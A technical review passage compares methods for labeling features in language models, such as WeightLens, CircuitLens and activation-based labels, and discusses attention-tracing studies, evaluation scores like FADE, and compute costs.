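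Finally, a language model describes each group. Its prompt instructs it to look for repeated words, punctuation and positions in the masked snippets before considering their meaning. It must answer in one sentence of fewer than 20 words or report that it found no concept. A second prompt merges the group descriptions into one sentence.

In one version, the second prompt also contains the tokens that WeightLens validated, with an instruction to include them even if they don't fit the other descriptions. This can add a use of the feature that didn't appear in the passages, but it can also make the label less coherent. For example, the plotting feature's label would have to mention "receptor" alongside the code.

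### What the tracing adds to a label

Feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on assorted entities, and its traced tokens include words of reference such as "the" and "former". CircuitLens sorted the feature's passages into several groups. The entities within each group had something in common, but only the traced tokens revealed a pattern that covered all the groups. The feature seems to respond to references to things already introduced. The grouping was finer than necessary, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that different settings might produce broader groups.

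Feature 91 in layer 21 is easier to understand from its output. It fires on "on" and on certain verbs. In one passage, it fired at the end of "shall be conducted on", and the model continued with "the basis of". In another, it fired at "is proposed" in a sentence about a new mechanism, and the model's next sentence said that the mechanism "is based on" something. In both cases, the feature makes the model produce a phrase about what something is based on. In the second case, that phrase came a few words later, so a method that looks only at the next token could miss it.

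Feature 612 in the same layer has at least three groups of passages. In one, it often fires on common words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the", which reveal little about its role, but it consistently helps the model produce the names of body parts, such as "knee" after "flexion in". The upstream features in this group include one for arms and other body parts and one for joints and bone diseases. The second group's upstream features respond to dashes and expressions containing them, while the third group's respond to medical text and abbreviations. This is good evidence that the groups reflect different causes, although the groups had no interpretation until the researchers examined the upstream features' labels.

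A feature can have one meaning even when its passages fall into several groups, as a fourth feature in the study shows. It fires on colours, mostly those of clothes and containers. At a distance limit of 0.7, CircuitLens made one group for white clothes and another for green or black boxes and bags, and left out white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. At a limit of 0.8, it put all the passages in one group, which describes the feature better.

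Golimblevskaia and colleagues report the average number of groups per feature for four layers of Gemma-2-2B. Features in layer 0 average 1.05 groups, which is expected because only that layer's own attention heads come before them. The average rises to 4.5 in layer 7, then drops to 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. The researchers treat the figure for layer 7 as a sign of polysemantic features, but the colour feature suggests that some of these groups are narrower versions of one concept. Layer 12 has the most features for which no group forms, because all their passages are outliers.

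A few upstream features also recur in most passages for both feature 612 and the colour feature. They fire often, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. The method removes only rare contributors, so these common ones remain and can make passages with unrelated causes look more alike.

### What CircuitLens gives up

CircuitLens computes contributions that are valid only for the passages it sampled, whereas WeightLens computes a feature's links once, from weights that are the same for every text. If the corpus doesn't contain one of the feature's uses, CircuitLens's label will omit it, which is the problem that reading weights was supposed to avoid. Its descriptions scored best when the researchers used a corpus about 100 times larger. CircuitLens also still relies on a language model to write the label.

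The corpus is also limited because Golimblevskaia and colleagues split their texts into single sentences and discarded the shortest and longest 5%. A feature that depends on the previous sentence may therefore look different in this sample or not fire at all.

The computing costs below are for one Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Stage | Amount of work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations on 24 million tokens | All layers, once | 5 |
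| Tracing inputs and clustering | 1,000 features | 8 |
| Tracing effects on 5 new tokens | The same 1,000 features | 4 more |
| Tracing effects on 15 new tokens (estimate) | The same 1,000 features | 12 more |

The transcoders for Gemma-2-2B have about 426,000 features across 26 layers. At these rates, tracing the inputs of all of them would take about 3,400 GPU-hours, and adding effects on 15 new tokens would bring the total to about 8,500. That is a lot of compute for a small model, but labeling only a few thousand features would be manageable.

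### Why does a head attend to one token and not another?

CircuitLens finds out which tokens a head carried information from, but takes the attention pattern as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the pattern itself. A head's score for two tokens, before the softmax turns scores into attention weights, is a sum over pairs of features:

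score = Σ a_q × a_k × (d_qᵀ W_QK d_k) + remaining terms

Here q is a feature active at the attending token (the query side), and k is a feature active at the token that might receive attention (the key side). Their activations are a_q and a_k, and their decoder vectors are d_q and d_k. W_QK is the product of the head's query and key matrices, so the expression in brackets is fixed. The remaining terms come from constants and the part of the residual stream that the features don't reconstruct.

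Ge and colleagues had already written the attention score as a sum over pairs of features, but a head with 16,384 features has about 268 million pairs, too many to examine from the weights. On a particular text, only pairs of active features matter. If 60 features are active at each token, there are 3,600 such pairs for each pair of tokens, and a few may account for most of the score. In one head and one example text, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found that a single pair was much stronger than any other. With the subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues, researchers can also select pairs on any prompt and measure how much of the attention score those pairs produce.

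Kamath and colleagues also had to determine which heads matter for a link between two features. If a layer has ten heads and five layers lie between the features, information can pass through one head or none in each layer, so there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, possible routes. To avoid this, they trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and traced links only between neighbouring layers. Each link through attention then uses one head at a time, and they can compute each head's share of the link, which they call the head loading.

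Explaining features by the links between SAE features gives up an advantage of transcoders, because links that pass through an MLP layer may then apply only to the prompt under study.

One of their examples is the text about Aunt Sally, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt". The earlier tracing method had shown only that the model copied the name from its first appearance. The new analysis finds two steps:

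1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the token before it, because features for first names on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. The heads carry over the information that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". Their scores depend partly on whether a token is a name at all, and partly on whether it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

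The researchers tested the second step by suppressing the features for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally". They did this only in the chosen heads' computation of attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10% of the heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They suggest that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending.

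An attention score usually combines several interactions. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for a token that follows "Mary". Features for names of aunts and uncles also match each other on the query and key sides. The "Mary" features interacted little with the aunt-or-uncle features. A label for a head that named only one of these interactions would leave out part of why it attends to "Sue".

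Another example shows why the labels of upstream features may not be enough to explain a downstream feature. The researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they changed the colour to red, it answered "No". A feature for plausible properties fired in the first case and one for contradictory statements in the second. Both received strong input from the "banana" token, mostly from features for nouns in general and some for bananas. These inputs differed slightly between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain why one feature fired instead of the other.

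The feature for plausible properties and the feature for contradictions received input from different sets of attention heads. In the heads feeding the first, banana features on the key side and yellow features on the query side raised the attention score, while banana and red lowered it. In the heads feeding the second, the effects were reversed. When the researchers suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one on the query side of these heads, the model's answer switched from "Yes" to "No". Someone labeling the two features from a list of upstream features would therefore have had trouble telling them apart without knowing which heads carried the information and why they attended to "banana".

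The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23", features for numbers that are five apart interacted with the feature for "5". Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign, in this example or the banana one, that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the question. They call their conclusions about these heads preliminary, and the roles they assign to heads apply only to the prompts they studied.

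The method explains attention only partly. A token with a high score may still receive little attention, because the softmax also depends on the other tokens' scores. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may have to explain why it didn't attend to the others, and the method can't yet find the important negative interactions automatically. The method also omits position in models with rotary embeddings, because that information isn't in the residual stream. In a multiple-choice example, Haiku attended to the correct option because of features for correct answers, but error nodes hid how those features got information from the question.

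Outside Anthropic, public tools have begun to include the same kind of explanation. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs use replacements for the MLP and attention layers, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained. The page for an attention feature lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for interacting directions without an SAE or any other training.

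### Writing rules for attention features

Kamath and colleagues explain why a head attends to a token in a particular text. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for rules that apply to many texts. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and described that SAE's features in terms of SAE features in the layer's input.

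A feature in a head's output depends on two fixed numbers. The value score measures how much a feature on the key token pushes the output feature up or down if the head attends to that token. The attention score, in their use, measures how strongly a query feature and a key feature attract attention together. These combine to produce three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules:** the feature fires if one pattern appears earlier in the text and another appears at the current token. For example, a first-layer feature fires on "then" if "If" came before it.
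- **Absence rules:** a pattern prevents the feature from firing. A feature that fires at the end of web addresses looks for "://" followed by "com", but the word "twitter" suppresses it.
- **Counting rules:** the feature fires only if a pattern appears often enough. One first-layer feature tends to fire more strongly when "games" appears several times.

The absence rule for "twitter" works mainly because "twitter" takes attention away from "://". Suppose the head's scores are 2 for "://" and 3 for "twitter", and ignore the rest of the text. Then "://" gets all the attention when "twitter" is absent but only 27% when it is present, and "twitter" itself contributes almost nothing to the feature. An explainer that reads only passages where the feature fires would have difficulty finding this rule, because those passages rarely contain "twitter".

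The counting rule works through the same competition in reverse. Suppose the first token of a text has an attention score of 2 and each "games" has a score of 1. One "games" then gets 27% of the attention, and three get 52%. If the feature needs 40% to turn on, it is off after the first "games" and on after the third.

To find skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues start with the 100 key features that have the highest value scores. For each, they take the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs out of about 604 million. They rank these pairs either by multiplying the two scores, which needs only the weights, or by measuring how much each pair affects the output feature on a small set of texts. The second ranking found more of the activations with fewer rules but produced more false positives.

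They then tested whether the rules could predict if a feature was on, without using the head's actual attention weights. They conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Features in later layers needed more rules than those in early layers and were still harder to predict.

The test was fairly easy. The positive examples were texts on which the feature fired most strongly, and the negative ones were random texts on which it was off. Random texts are rarely similar enough to the positive ones to expose a rule that is too broad. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which especially matters for features that depend on context, where it is often important to know which similar texts leave the feature off.

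The number of absence rules is also uncertain. For most features with a skip-gram rule, the researchers found a possible distractor, a key feature that attracts more attention than the right one but has a negative value score. They searched the weights of 24,576 features for a single example. With so many candidates, one may often meet both conditions by chance. The link could then be interference, like the one from "Penh" to the feature for "all".

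A second experiment gives better evidence that some of these rules are real. For first-layer features, the researchers took texts that matched a skip-gram rule and began each one with a token that activates the distractor. The feature's activation fell on average, and it fell further as they added more copies of the token. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that match a skip-gram rule also contain the distractor.

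Each rule uses only one feature from each token, so the rules miss cases where several features affect the attention score together. For instance, a pair of features for "If" and "then" might raise the score, while a pair of position features cancels the increase when the two words are far apart. The search also assumes that the key features that attract attention supply the content the head copies. This would be false for a head that copies adjectives from the previous token, because it would attend to the token based on its position but copy information about its meaning.

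In the first layer, the rules can refer directly to tokens. In later layers, they refer to SAE features, which may depend on earlier features. Friedman and colleagues suggest expanding these features into rules about tokens, but the resulting lists grow longer with each layer, and the expansion is only approximate when there are MLP layers between the attention layers. Alternatively, the rules can keep the SAE features and use their existing labels, most of which come from activating passages.

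## Do labels from connections beat labels from activating examples?

One label can be better than another in several ways. Someone who wants to know when a feature fires needs a label that covers the inputs that activate it, while someone who wants to steer a model with the feature needs a label that describes its effect on the output. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also distinguish how well an explanation fits each observation alone from how well it accounts for several observations together (co-explanation). Labels from connections might do well on co-explanation, but the tests researchers have used to compare the two kinds of label measure only how well one label fits one feature.

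### An input test and an output test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test each label in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the label passes if the average of these is higher for the first five.

In the output test, they force the feature on while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They use four strengths for each prompt, which gives 12 short texts. They do the same with each of two random features to get two more sets. GPT-4o mini reads the label and has to pick the set that matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

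Each test favours labels written from similar evidence. MaxAct labels, which are written from activating passages, describe the kind of text that the input test requires. TokenChange and the output test both force the feature on and examine how the output changes. The input test is also lenient, because a sparse feature is off on most text. Its average activation on the neutral sentences will often be zero, and then one activating token in any of the other five sentences is enough to pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that this is why longer labels do well on the test.

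They scored 40 features per layer from each SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 80 neurons per layer from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. MaxAct beat VocabProj and TokenChange on the input test across models but lost to them on the output test. The table gives the percentage of Llama neuron labels that passed.

| Source of the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages (MaxAct) | 85.6 | 36.9 |
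| Activating passages, best of several labels (MaxAct++) | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Logit projection (VocabProj) | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Measured changes in logits (TokenChange) | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three, with the raw evidence combined | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three, with the finished labels joined | 84.9 | 44.6 |

The output scores are low for every method. If GPT-4o mini recognised the right texts for some neurons and guessed for the rest, it recognised them for about 19% of neurons with VocabProj labels and 5% with MaxAct labels. So labels from the logit projection (VocabProj) are better here, but most of them still fail to identify what the neuron does.

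The gap on the input test was much smaller for SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, likely because Gemma's embeddings are tied. Labels written from VocabProj and TokenChange evidence together passed 53.1% of the time, 3.5 points behind MaxAct. On the output test, VocabProj labels passed 56.5% of the time, TokenChange labels 54.9% and MaxAct labels 49.2%.

Combining the evidence helped most on these Gemma features. An explainer that saw both activating passages and the logit projection wrote labels that passed the input test 66.9% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that labels from all three sources consistently beat those from any one source, apart from MaxAct++ on the input test. The Llama neurons are another exception, since VocabProj alone did slightly better on the output test than either combination. Its lead over the joined labels is within the margin of error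 of about two points, so combining brought no clear gain there.

An earlier attempt to explain features by their outputs also had weak results. Liu and Deng write that OpenAI's 2023 next-token explanations of neurons generally fell short of the baseline, which fits with neurons being polysemantic.

### Four scores for one label

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each label four scores from 0 to 1, which provide much more detail than a pass or a fail. The judge is usually GPT-4o mini.

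Clarity measures whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the feature. The judge writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text:

clarity = |2 × P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

Here a_c is the activation on a text written from the label, a_n is the activation on a random passage, and P is the share of all such pairs in which a_c is higher. If a_c is higher in 90% of the pairs, clarity is 0.8, and if it is higher in half, clarity is 0. Read literally, the formula gives ties no credit, so a label whose texts never activate a sparse feature would score a perfect 1. The software presumably gives ties half credit.

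Responsiveness uses only natural text. The judge rates passages from across the feature's range of activations as unrelated to the label, partly related or clearly related. Puri and colleagues discard the partly related ones and apply the same formula to the other two groups.

Purity uses the same ratings but depends much more on the strongest activations. The researchers sort the passages by activation and compute the average precision:

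purity = Σ (r_j − r_(j−1)) × p_j

At each rank j, p_j is the share of the first j passages that match the label, and r_j is the share of all matching passages that are among those j.

A label that covers only part of a feature's behaviour can score well on responsiveness and badly on purity. Suppose the label for the Gemma feature that fires on both plotting code and "receptor" mentions only "receptor". In a sample of 100 passages ranked from strongest activation to weakest, the third and fifth contain "receptor", the first, second and fourth contain plotting code, and the other 95 are unrelated and barely activate the feature. The receptor passages rank above nearly all the others, so responsiveness is 0.95. But precision is only 1/3 at the first receptor passage and 2/5 at the second, so purity, the average of the two, is 0.37.

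Faithfulness measures the effect on the output. The researchers let the model continue random passages with the feature scaled by various factors, and the judge rates whether each continuation expresses the label's concept:

faithfulness = max(max(R) − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0)

R lists the share of continuations with the concept at each factor, and R_0 is the share when the feature is off. If the share is 10% with the feature off and 40% at the most effective factor, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. Since the formula uses the most effective of several factors, random variation alone can give a score slightly above zero. The formula also can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept.

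Puri and colleagues show that judging labels by a single score can be misleading. Among Llama neuron labels that another group had optimised for simulation scores, the 10% with the highest scores were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

They also compared labels from the logit projection with labels from activating passages, using 1,000 SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Their version of the usual procedure, MaxAct\*, samples 15 of the 1,000 passages that activate a feature most strongly.

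| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit projection | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| MaxAct\* | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

As in the output test, the logit projection does best on faithfulness, which measures the feature's effects. On the other three scores, it is close to Neuronpedia and well behind MaxAct\*, so how it compares with labels from passages depends on how carefully those labels were written. Its lead on faithfulness is uncertain. In another of the study's comparisons, apparently with the same MaxAct\* labels, MaxAct\* has identical scores on the other three measures but a faithfulness of 0.17. The difference between its two faithfulness scores is half as large as the logit projection's lead.

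### WeightLens against labels from passages

Golimblevskaia and colleagues used the four scores to compare WeightLens with Neuronpedia and MaxAct\* on about 250 transcoder features from each of ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the averages over the ten layers.

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens, activating tokens only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
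| WeightLens with promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens with promoted tokens, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct\* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens labels had higher clarity than both baselines in all ten layers. The method makes this likely, because it keeps only tokens that activate the feature when the model runs on them alone. A judge who reads "all" in a label will write sentences containing "all", and the feature will usually fire on them.

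The responsiveness result is weaker than the average suggests, because MaxAct\* did better in the earliest layers tested (0, 4, 7 and 10) and WeightLens did better only from layer 12 onward.

WeightLens scored lower on purity than both baselines in every layer, with the widest gap in layer 10 (0.29 against 0.55 for MaxAct\*). One would expect this from labels that omit a feature's context-dependent uses, as the "receptor" label does. Activating passages show those uses even when a reader can't tell which earlier tokens caused the feature to fire.

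Adding promoted tokens lowered clarity in every layer and did not improve faithfulness, although promoted tokens are supposed to describe the feature's effect. Clarity probably fell because some promoted tokens don't activate the feature, and the judge still wrote sentences based on them.

### Were the features easy ones?

WeightLens finds a label for only about a third of Gemma's features, so it matters which 250 features per layer Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored. They claim that WeightLens matches or exceeds existing methods on features that don't depend on context, and their results suggest that they scored only such features.

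The baselines appear in two sets of results, one for WeightLens and one for CircuitLens. Their labels come from the same two methods both times, so large differences in their scores must come mainly from the choice of features. In six of the ten layers, the baselines scored higher in the WeightLens comparison. For example, Neuronpedia's clarity in layer 12 was 0.28 in the WeightLens comparison and 0.14 in the CircuitLens comparison. In layer 21, it was 0.50 and 0.36. In the other four layers (4, 10, 15 and 23), the baseline scores agree to within 0.01, which suggests that the researchers scored the same features in both comparisons.

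Adding WeightLens tokens to CircuitLens labels raised clarity by an average of 0.13 in those four layers and by 0.04 in the other six. We would expect the larger gain in those four if the shared features are ones that WeightLens could label. The researchers don't say outright how they selected the features, but the result fits the idea that the WeightLens comparison used only features with a validated token.

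The comparison between labels is still fair, since all the methods described the same features. But it doesn't show how WeightLens would do on a whole dictionary, where it would leave most features unlabeled. Neuronpedia's labels are also worse for the features that WeightLens can't label, so those features are the hardest to label by either method.

Using WeightLens labels where they exist and Neuronpedia's elsewhere would probably help a little. If WeightLens can label a third of the features in layer 21, as it can in the model as a whole, and the CircuitLens comparison used a typical sample from that layer, Neuronpedia's clarity would be about 0.29 on the features WeightLens can't label. Combining the labels would then raise the layer's average clarity from 0.36 to about 0.43, but lower purity by about 0.03.

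### CircuitLens and the size of the corpus

CircuitLens traces a feature's connections on particular passages, so its labels can cover context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested it on a corpus of 24 million tokens and on the 2.3-billion-token corpus they used for MaxAct\*. The averages below are again over ten layers. Faithfulness was between 0.03 and 0.04 for every method.

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
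|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| The same, with WeightLens tokens added | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MaxAct\*, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The comparison on the larger corpus is the best evidence that connections improve a label. Both methods sampled passages from the strongest activations in the same text, and CircuitLens differed mainly in masking the irrelevant tokens and grouping the passages by their causes. CircuitLens scored 0.19 higher on clarity, 0.07 higher on responsiveness and 0.02 higher on purity.

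CircuitLens normally uses 100 passages per feature, while MaxAct\* uses 15. That probably explains little of the difference, because Puri and colleagues found that using 50 passages instead of 15 raised the clarity of MaxAct\* labels on SAE features only from 0.57 to 0.60.

CircuitLens also leads on clarity in the six layers where the researchers seem to have scored a broader set of features, averaging 0.56 to MaxAct\*'s 0.39. Both had a purity of 0.60. CircuitLens labels seem to identify more precisely what triggers a feature, but they don't cover more of its strong activations.

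On the smaller corpus, CircuitLens matched MaxAct\* only on clarity. Its responsiveness was lower in all ten layers. Only the clarity averages support Golimblevskaia and colleagues' description of these labels as competitive, though the paper notes that the labels sometimes beat the activation-based baselines. Adding WeightLens tokens recovered some of the loss.

The size of the corpus may not be the only reason for the drop. CircuitLens sampled from the whole range of activations on the smaller corpus, but only from the strongest on the larger one. Labels built from weak activations may describe the feature more completely and still score worse, because purity depends mainly on the strongest passages. Sampling from the whole range on the larger corpus, or only from the strongest activations on the smaller one, would test this.

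### How far can the scores be trusted?

The judge, GPT-4o mini, makes mistakes. Puri and colleagues compared its ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. It agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the label and on 79% of those GPT-4o rated as clearly related. Unrelated passages were about 12 times as common as clearly related ones. If GPT-4o mini rated just 2% of the unrelated passages as clearly related, almost a quarter of its "clearly related" group would be wrong, and even a perfect label would lose purity.

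Such errors probably favour WeightLens, if anything, because it is easier to check whether a passage contains "all" than whether it is about a process or methodology. WeightLens still had lower purity, so the gap is probably real.

Puri and colleagues also warn that a judge might treat a feature for a concept in English text as a feature for the concept itself, and mention the language only when it isn't English. GPT-4o mini may also prefer its own phrasing when it judges labels that it wrote. But it didn't write the plain WeightLens token lists, and they had higher clarity than the version it rewrote, so this preference can't explain their lead.

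Each layer's average is also uncertain because, as Puri and colleagues note, the scores vary widely between features. If the standard deviation were 0.35, which is plausible for a score between 0 and 1, an average over 250 features would have a margin of error of about 0.04. Most of the differences in clarity and purity are larger than this, but many of the differences in responsiveness are not.

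All the methods score close to zero on faithfulness for transcoder features, so it can't distinguish between them. One likely reason for the low scores is the redundancy that makes steering a single transcoder feature have little effect. Another is that transcoder features describe only what one MLP layer adds to the residual stream, while the SAE features that Puri and colleagues tested in layer 20 describe the whole stream. In their experiments, labels for those SAE features had a faithfulness of 0.10 to 0.29, compared with about 0.01 for labels of MLP neurons in the same layer.

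Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar gap on their output test, where the best methods reached about 66% on residual stream features and 45% to 50% on MLP features. To test a transcoder feature's label against the output, researchers would have to change several related features at once, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest. Until they do, the scores provide no evidence about whether a label from connections describes a transcoder feature's effects better than a label from passages.

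The baselines could also be stronger. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that nobody has documented in detail how Neuronpedia wrote its labels. MaxAct\* is a stronger baseline because Puri and colleagues improved its prompts using the same four scores. But they tuned it on layer 20, and they also found ways to improve it further. On SAE features, clarity rose by 0.03 when they used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini as the explainer, by 0.04 when they showed the explainer 20 worked examples instead of two, and by 0.03 when they gave it 50 passages instead of 15. If these gains added up and carried over to transcoder features, they would cover most of WeightLens's average lead of 0.13 on clarity.

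Han and colleagues' SAGE would be a stronger baseline, since it did far better than Neuronpedia on a test much like clarity. None of the studies compares SAGE with labels from connections.

It is also unclear whether the results hold for larger dictionaries. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the methods on transcoders with 16,384 features per layer. For SAEs on the same model, Puri and colleagues found that the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 to 0.29 when the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect that features in larger dictionaries are narrower and therefore harder to describe precisely. Reading the weights might help with narrow features that respond to particular tokens, but it might also miss more features that activate only in a specific context.

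### Labels made only from other labels

WeightLens comes closest to building a label from the labels of earlier features, since a feature can inherit their tokens. But its scores don't separate inherited tokens from those that come directly from the de-embedding, and the tokens also have to pass a test on the model. So the scores don't measure how good a label built only from earlier features' labels would be.

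None of the comparisons above scores labels of that kind. Liu and Deng (2026) don't score their weight-based categories against labels from activating passages. In their work on the fruit fly, Yin and Cardona infer a unit's function from descriptions of its neighbours, but they have no equivalent of a label from activating passages.

### What the labels cost

Reading weights takes much less compute than running a model on a large corpus. For Gemma-2-2B, WeightLens needs about 87 billion virtual weights to cover every pair of transcoder layers, which a modern GPU should be able to compute in minutes using matrix multiplications. Testing the candidate tokens for all the features requires at most one short model run for each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

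The other methods have to process far more text. The table extends the rates that Golimblevskaia and colleagues measured for CircuitLens to all the transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. For MaxAct\*, it counts only the recording of activations. For all methods, the table leaves out training the transcoders, which every method needs, and running the language model that writes the labels.

| Method | Tokens to process | Estimated GPU-hours |
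|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 256,000 | Less than 1 |
| MaxAct\* | 2.3 billion | 480 |
| CircuitLens, smaller corpus | 24 million, plus tracing | 3,400 |
| CircuitLens, larger corpus | 2.3 billion, plus tracing | 3,900 |

For MaxAct\* and CircuitLens, processing the corpus takes the same compute whether one labels ten features or all of them. The compute for tracing grows with the number of features, so CircuitLens makes more sense for a few hundred features of particular interest. The table includes only input tracing. Following the effects on 15 new tokens would more than double the compute for tracing, but on the larger corpus, tracing effects raised average clarity only from 0.60 to 0.62.

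The explainer model adds comparatively little to the cost. At the rate EleutherAI estimated for GPT-2 features with an open model, writing one label for each of Gemma's features would cost about $370. CircuitLens would cost several times as much, because it writes a description for every group of passages and then merges them. WeightLens can work without an explainer.

VocabProj and TokenChange also need little compute, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend them as efficient substitutes for activating passages in many cases. Their results support this recommendation most strongly for steering residual stream features and least for predicting when a neuron fires.

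Checking a label can take more work than writing it. WeightLens can write a label without a corpus, but scoring that label for responsiveness and purity requires activations on a large body of natural text. The judge also has to read the passages. In Puri and colleagues' comparison of judges, GPT-4o rated about 288,000 passages. If that covered 1,000 features, as in their other experiments, each label took about 288 ratings to check.
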